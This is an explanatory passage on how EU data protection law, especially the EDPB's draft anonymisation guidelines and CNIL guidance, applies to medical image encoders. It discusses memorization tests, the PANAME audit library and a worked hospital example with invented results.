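Medical data is often available only on application. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC hospital records, asks researchers to treat models derived from restricted data as sensitive and to share them under the same agreement as the data. This limits who receives the weights, but a recipient can still pass them on or lose them in a security breach. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, does not count a contract as a legal prohibition. It says a contract can only complement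 technical measures, because the parties may revise or ignore it.

A developer can get much stronger protection by keeping the model on its own servers and letting a small group of approved researchers query it but not download it.

### How far copies travel

Open weights often end up in models that the original developer doesn't know about. Genmod, a tool presented in CNIL's *AI* (2026), traces the ancestors and descendants of open-weight models. A user who finds that a model has memorized personal data can look up related models that may have retained the same data. CNIL released the tool in November 2025 and updated it in August 2026. It now updates its records weekly from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a search through all generations takes about 20 seconds.

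Suppose a hospital publishes an encoder, a university fine-tunes it to detect tuberculosis, and a company merges the university's version with another model. If the university and the company publish their versions on Hugging Face and name the model they started from, the hospital could find them with Genmod. The hospital would still have to ask each publisher to withdraw its model. Genmod can't find a private copy, or a product that uses the encoder without mentioning it.

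People who build on a published encoder may also know little about what it memorized. The DINOv3 paper reports no memorization test, and neither does the paper on SigLIP 2, a family of image and text encoders that Google released in 2025.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024. According to CNIL, the opinion requires regulators to decide case by case. A model designed to produce or infer information about people in its training set contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

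- someone identifies people in the training set, directly or indirectly, from the model's parameters
- someone extracts their personal data by querying the model.

A developer who wants to rely on anonymity has to document the evidence for it, which in most cases includes the results of attack tests. The likelihood of identification has to be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero.

CNIL also accepts that if a model fails this test, use of a well-protected system containing it may still fall outside the GDPR, provided that users have no realistic way to access or copy the model. The provider must always run attack tests on the complete system, and CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check the conclusion. The model itself remains subject to the GDPR. This route suits a query service but not published weights, since anyone who downloads them has direct access to the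 model.

The GDPR does not prohibit the release of a model that contains personal data, but the provider needs a lawful basis for processing the data and must inform the people concerned, let them exercise their rights and keep the model secure. Companies that distribute or use the model also have obligations. These are hard to meet with open weights, because a request to delete personal data would require every holder of a copy to act. CNIL plans further recommendations on non-anonymous models and open source, with a public consultation.

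### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that they are meant to replace a 2014 opinion. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The law itself may also change. In July, the law firm SKW Schwarz noted that EU negotiations on the Digital Omnibus package also touched on the concept of personal data. An assessor should therefore record which version of the guidelines they used.

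The EDPB proposes three criteria for anonymous data:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of details that relates to a single person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a person's record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Data are anonymous if they meet all three criteria. If they fail one, they need further analysis, because the failure might not allow anyone to single out a person.

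The No Inference criterion is the closest to the tests in the earlier sections. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data under assessment, and not be available from general knowledge or information about the population at large.

The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. When the bank applies this pattern to a new customer, the prediction concerns an identifiable person and may harm them. But the prediction isn't evidence that the old records contain the customer's personal data, because the customer was never in them. An encoder that associates a kind of background with basketballs makes the same kind of inference about a new photograph. In the déjà vu tests, this association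 counts as a dataset-level correlation.

### Paragraph 71: comparing data with and without a person

Paragraph 71 describes how to show whether an inference depends on a person's own record:

1. **Tracing.** Ideally, the assessor follows the steps that led to the inference.
2. **Comparison.** If the process is too opaque, the assessor produces a second version of the data without the person's records and repeats the inference.
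3. **Presumption.** If neither is possible, for example because someone has deleted the original data, the assessor can show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or population data. This creates a presumption that the inference did not rely on the person's record, which others can challenge.

A footnote formalises the comparison. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without John Smith's records, and A the anonymisation process. An inference about Smith relies on his records if it works only with A(D), and on general patterns in the data about people if it works equally well with A(D) and A(D′).

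The EDPB does not mention the déjà vu tests here, so any link to them is an interpretation. If A is read as the training procedure, the comparison closely resembles the two-model test, with A(D) as the target model and A(D′) as the reference model.

The two-model test removes many people's records at once, whereas the EDPB's comparison removes one person's. The EDPB defines a record as everything in the data known to relate to the same individual, so a hospital making this comparison has to leave out all of a patient's scans, not just one.

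Comparing one pair of models also gives weak evidence about one person, because guesses vary between training runs. The hospital could instead train 20 encoders, each on a random half of its patients. Suppose ten trained on a particular patient's scans, and all ten correctly infer a pacemaker from a crop that doesn't show it, but only one of the other ten does. Then the correct inferences very probably depend on having trained on that patient's scans. The hospital can use the same 20 encoders to check every other patient.

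The presumption resembles the one-model test. If a simple classifier also infers the pacemaker from the crop, the hospital has evidence that the model's guess relies on general patterns. If the classifier fails, that is much weaker evidence of memorization, because simple classifiers miss many real correlations.

The EDPB allows the presumption only when tracing and comparison aren't possible. A hospital that still has its scans and enough computing power should therefore retrain. For a web-scale encoder, retraining could cost millions, and the draft doesn't settle whether cost alone justifies using the presumption.

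Comparing only the guesses can also miss a change in confidence. Suppose general medical knowledge suggests a 60% chance that a patient has a pacemaker, and the encoder raises this to 95%. The guess is "pacemaker" in both cases, so a déjà vu test would count the case as correlation. The criterion in another footnote is whether the data lead to a significantly different belief, on which someone might act. An insurer might well act on 95% but not on 60%. An assessor using the déjà vu tests for this purpose should therefore compare probabilities as well as guesses.

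### Paragraphs 79 and 82: membership and queries

Paragraph 79 covers membership inference, which can reveal something by itself or be a step towards another inference. In the EDPB's example, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex's data were in the original dataset. The original covered members of a rowing club, so Alex must be a member. Similarly, inferring that someone's data were used to train the HIV clinic's encoder would reveal their diagnosis.

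The EDPB also shows how knowing that someone is in a dataset can help reveal other facts about them. In one example, a table counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and part of the postcode. Someone who knows these details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, can infer the diagnosis. Someone who doesn't know that the patient is in the table may learn only a pattern in the population. A hospital that publishes both an encoder and statistics about its training patients should assess their privacy risks together.

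Paragraph 82 applies this reasoning to AI models, which store correlations between parts of the original information instead of the information itself. An outsider may be able to query a model with what they already know about someone and learn something new about them. If the result is specific and meaningful, the model fails the No Inference criterion. A déjà vu attack, for example, queries an encoder with part of a photograph.

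### Paragraph 87: when one exposed person is enough

Under paragraph 87, a technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The result has to be close enough to the truth, and reliable enough in the circumstances, for someone to distinguish that person and treat them differently, but it doesn't have to be perfectly accurate.

To violate the No Inference criterion, the attacker must also know which result to trust. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation. One inference is successful, but the attacker can only guess which one, so the criterion is not violated.

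In déjà vu tests, attackers can often tell which guesses are likely to be right by how closely the retrieved neighbours agree. Suppose an attacker uses an encoder to guess that 1,000 training patients have pacemakers, and the encoder has memorized one of them. If the guess for that patient looks like all the others, the attacker learns nothing useful. If 98 of the 100 scans nearest to that patient's show a pacemaker, and tests of the method show that such guesses are nearly always right, the attacker can pick out the patient. The assessor must then check whether a reference model gives the same guess with the same confidence.

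A low average risk can hide a legally important risk to individual patients. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. Protection can vary from person to person, but if some records are still personal data and the holder doesn't handle them separately, the whole dataset falls under the GDPR. Memorized patient data is hard to separate from the rest of an encoder's weights, so one clearly exposed patient could bring the entire model under the GDPR.

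The draft sets no minimum accuracy. An assessor has to explain what someone might do with the result, how confident they would need to be, and whether the attack would give them that confidence.

### How the release changes the result

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. The EDPB illustrates this with a research institute that keeps a table of patients' details under strong security and prevents its staff from copying it. Someone who knew that a particular patient was in the table could infer the diagnosis, but the institute concludes that no such person is likely to get the table. A hospital encoder could likewise be anonymous on a closed server but become personal data if released on a public website.

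For published weights, the assessor has to consider anyone who might download them, which can include insurers, journalists, neighbours and criminals. The assessor can exclude an attack because the necessary information is out of reach or the effort is disproportionate. Assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people is a weak reason to exclude one, and the EDPB warns against it because motives are hard to establish and can change.

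Computing costs are also a weak defence, because the EDPB considers most documented attack techniques affordable and expects AI agents to make them cheaper. Obtaining the extra information an attack needs, such as an exact hospital scan, may still be difficult.

A legal ban on an attack can make the attack unlikely if there is no evidence of a concrete risk that people will break the law. A developer who shares weights on application also has to consider whether recipients might pass them on. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify people, the EDPB would treat the weights as personal data for that transfer.

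### Hamburg's objection

Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that language models store no personal data, because training turns text into word fragments and abstract relationships between them. A model that outputs a true statement about someone may have assembled it from general patterns, and extracting training data can take disproportionate effort. On this view, people have rights over what a service outputs but not over the model itself. The authority still required training to be lawful, but argued that unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

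This argument partly fits the evidence on encoders, since many correct guesses come from correlation. But two-model tests have also detected memorization beyond correlation, which the abstract form of the weights did not prevent.

The EDPB's opinion, published five months after Hamburg's paper, also rejects a general answer for all models. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB adds that information can relate to a person even if revealing the link takes further processing, which describes an embedding well.

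Hamburg's approach works best when a company runs the model and can correct or block its outputs. When the weights are open, there may be no such company. If an insurer can use the weights on its own computer to identify a former patient, the patient's rights over a hospital's online service offer no protection.

### If someone extracts data after release

CNIL recommends regular reviews and a way for users to report problems, such as a contact form. If someone extracts personal data, the provider should prevent further use of the weakness and, where possible, find out whether anyone has exploited it and, if so, who.

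The provider must also determine whether a data breach has occurred. It must document any breach, notify CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and inform the people affected if the risk is high. CNIL may require the provider to retrain or remove the model, depending on how serious the incident and any GDPR violations are.

CNIL may not hold a provider liable for a breach if the provider carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable technical advance made the extraction possible, and the provider responded properly. A provider that ran good tests but kept poor records could therefore still be held liable.

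### The PANAME testing library

CNIL and its partners published the first version of PANAME, their library for privacy tests, on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). The library has tests for membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction, with or without access to a model's internals. About thirty companies tried it before release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*.

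The library divides an audit into five steps: connecting to the model, setting up the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and writing a report. It has connectors for OpenAI-style services, PyTorch classifiers and models in GGUF, a file format used mainly for language models. The published list includes no connector for self-supervised encoders. An assessor would probably have to write one, and add attacks such as EncoderMI or PartCrop if the library lacks them. Connecting a classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings would be easier, but the audit would then mainly measure the privacy risk to the classifier's training data.

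The partners caution that a negative result can't rule out leakage. They plan a scientific challenge and a practical workshop in early 2027.

Attack tests can involve personal data. For the trial of PANAME, CNIL told participants to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment, restrict access and keep records of the tests. They also had to ensure that nobody used the results to make decisions about individuals. A hospital that tests an encoder on HIV patients' scans needs similar precautions.

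### Example: from test results to a written decision

Suppose a hospital's HIV clinic has 2,400 patients with chest scans. The hospital fine-tunes DINOv3 on scans from a random half of them. Before testing, it decides that the attack should flag no more than 2% of these training patients. It then gives the attacker one scan per patient, using an exact training scan for each training patient, and sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 1% of the patients left out of training. The hospital compares three options, with these invented results.

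| Option | Left-out patients flagged | Training patients flagged | Disease AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publish the backbone | 12 of 1,200 | 96 of 1,200 | 0.86 |
| Publish a backbone fine-tuned with differential privacy | 12 of 1,200 | 14 of 1,200 | 0.78 |
| Offer a query service with the ordinary backbone | 12 of 1,200 | 15 of 1,200 | 0.86 |

The ordinary backbone fails because the attack flags 8% of the training patients. If one in 100 insurance applicants was in the training set, only about 7% of the applicants an insurer flagged would be training patients. That share would rise to about 67% if the insurer tested only people who live near the clinic and one in five of them was in the training set. Eighteen training patients also score higher than every patient left out of training, compared with about one expected by chance. The attack may therefore be able to single out some patients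 with confidence, which matters under paragraph 87.

The private backbone passes the test, but it is clearly worse at detecting disease. The hospital also has no evidence about how much DINOv3 had already memorized from web photographs, so it can't show that the whole model is anonymous.

The query service accepts only chest scans and returns rounded probabilities for a few lung findings. The attack on the complete service flags 1.25% of the training patients, with an upper limit of about 1.9% at 95% confidence, just within the hospital's target. Even among people near the clinic, about 24% of those flagged would be training patients, compared with 20% of those chosen at random. Two training patients score higher than every patient left out of training, which would happen by chance about one time in four. The hospital repeats the attack using all of each patient's scans and again finds no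 clear difference between the two groups.

The hospital chooses the query service. CNIL expects the file to include any data protection impact assessment, the advice of the data protection officer, the protective measures, the attack results and the remaining risks. The main statement could read:

The hospital will offer a query service and will not publish or share the model's weights. All the training patients attended an HIV clinic, so anyone who learned that a person's scan was in the training set would learn that person's diagnosis. The hospital considered attacks by insurers, employers, other hospitals and intruders, and assumed that they might have a patient's exact training scans. With the weights, an attack flagged 8% of training patients and 1% of other clinic patients, so the hospital treats the model as personal data and applies the GDPR to it. Through the service, the attack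 flagged 1.25% of training patients and 1% of others, and the hospital could not reliably identify anyone. It therefore considers the likelihood of identification through the service insignificant. The service accepts only chest scans, returns rounded probabilities, limits repeated queries and logs every use, and users cannot download the model. A stronger attack may still succeed, and an intruder may copy the weights. The hospital will repeat the tests every six months and after any model update, security incident or relevant new attack, and it will suspend the service if an attack reliably identifies any training patient.
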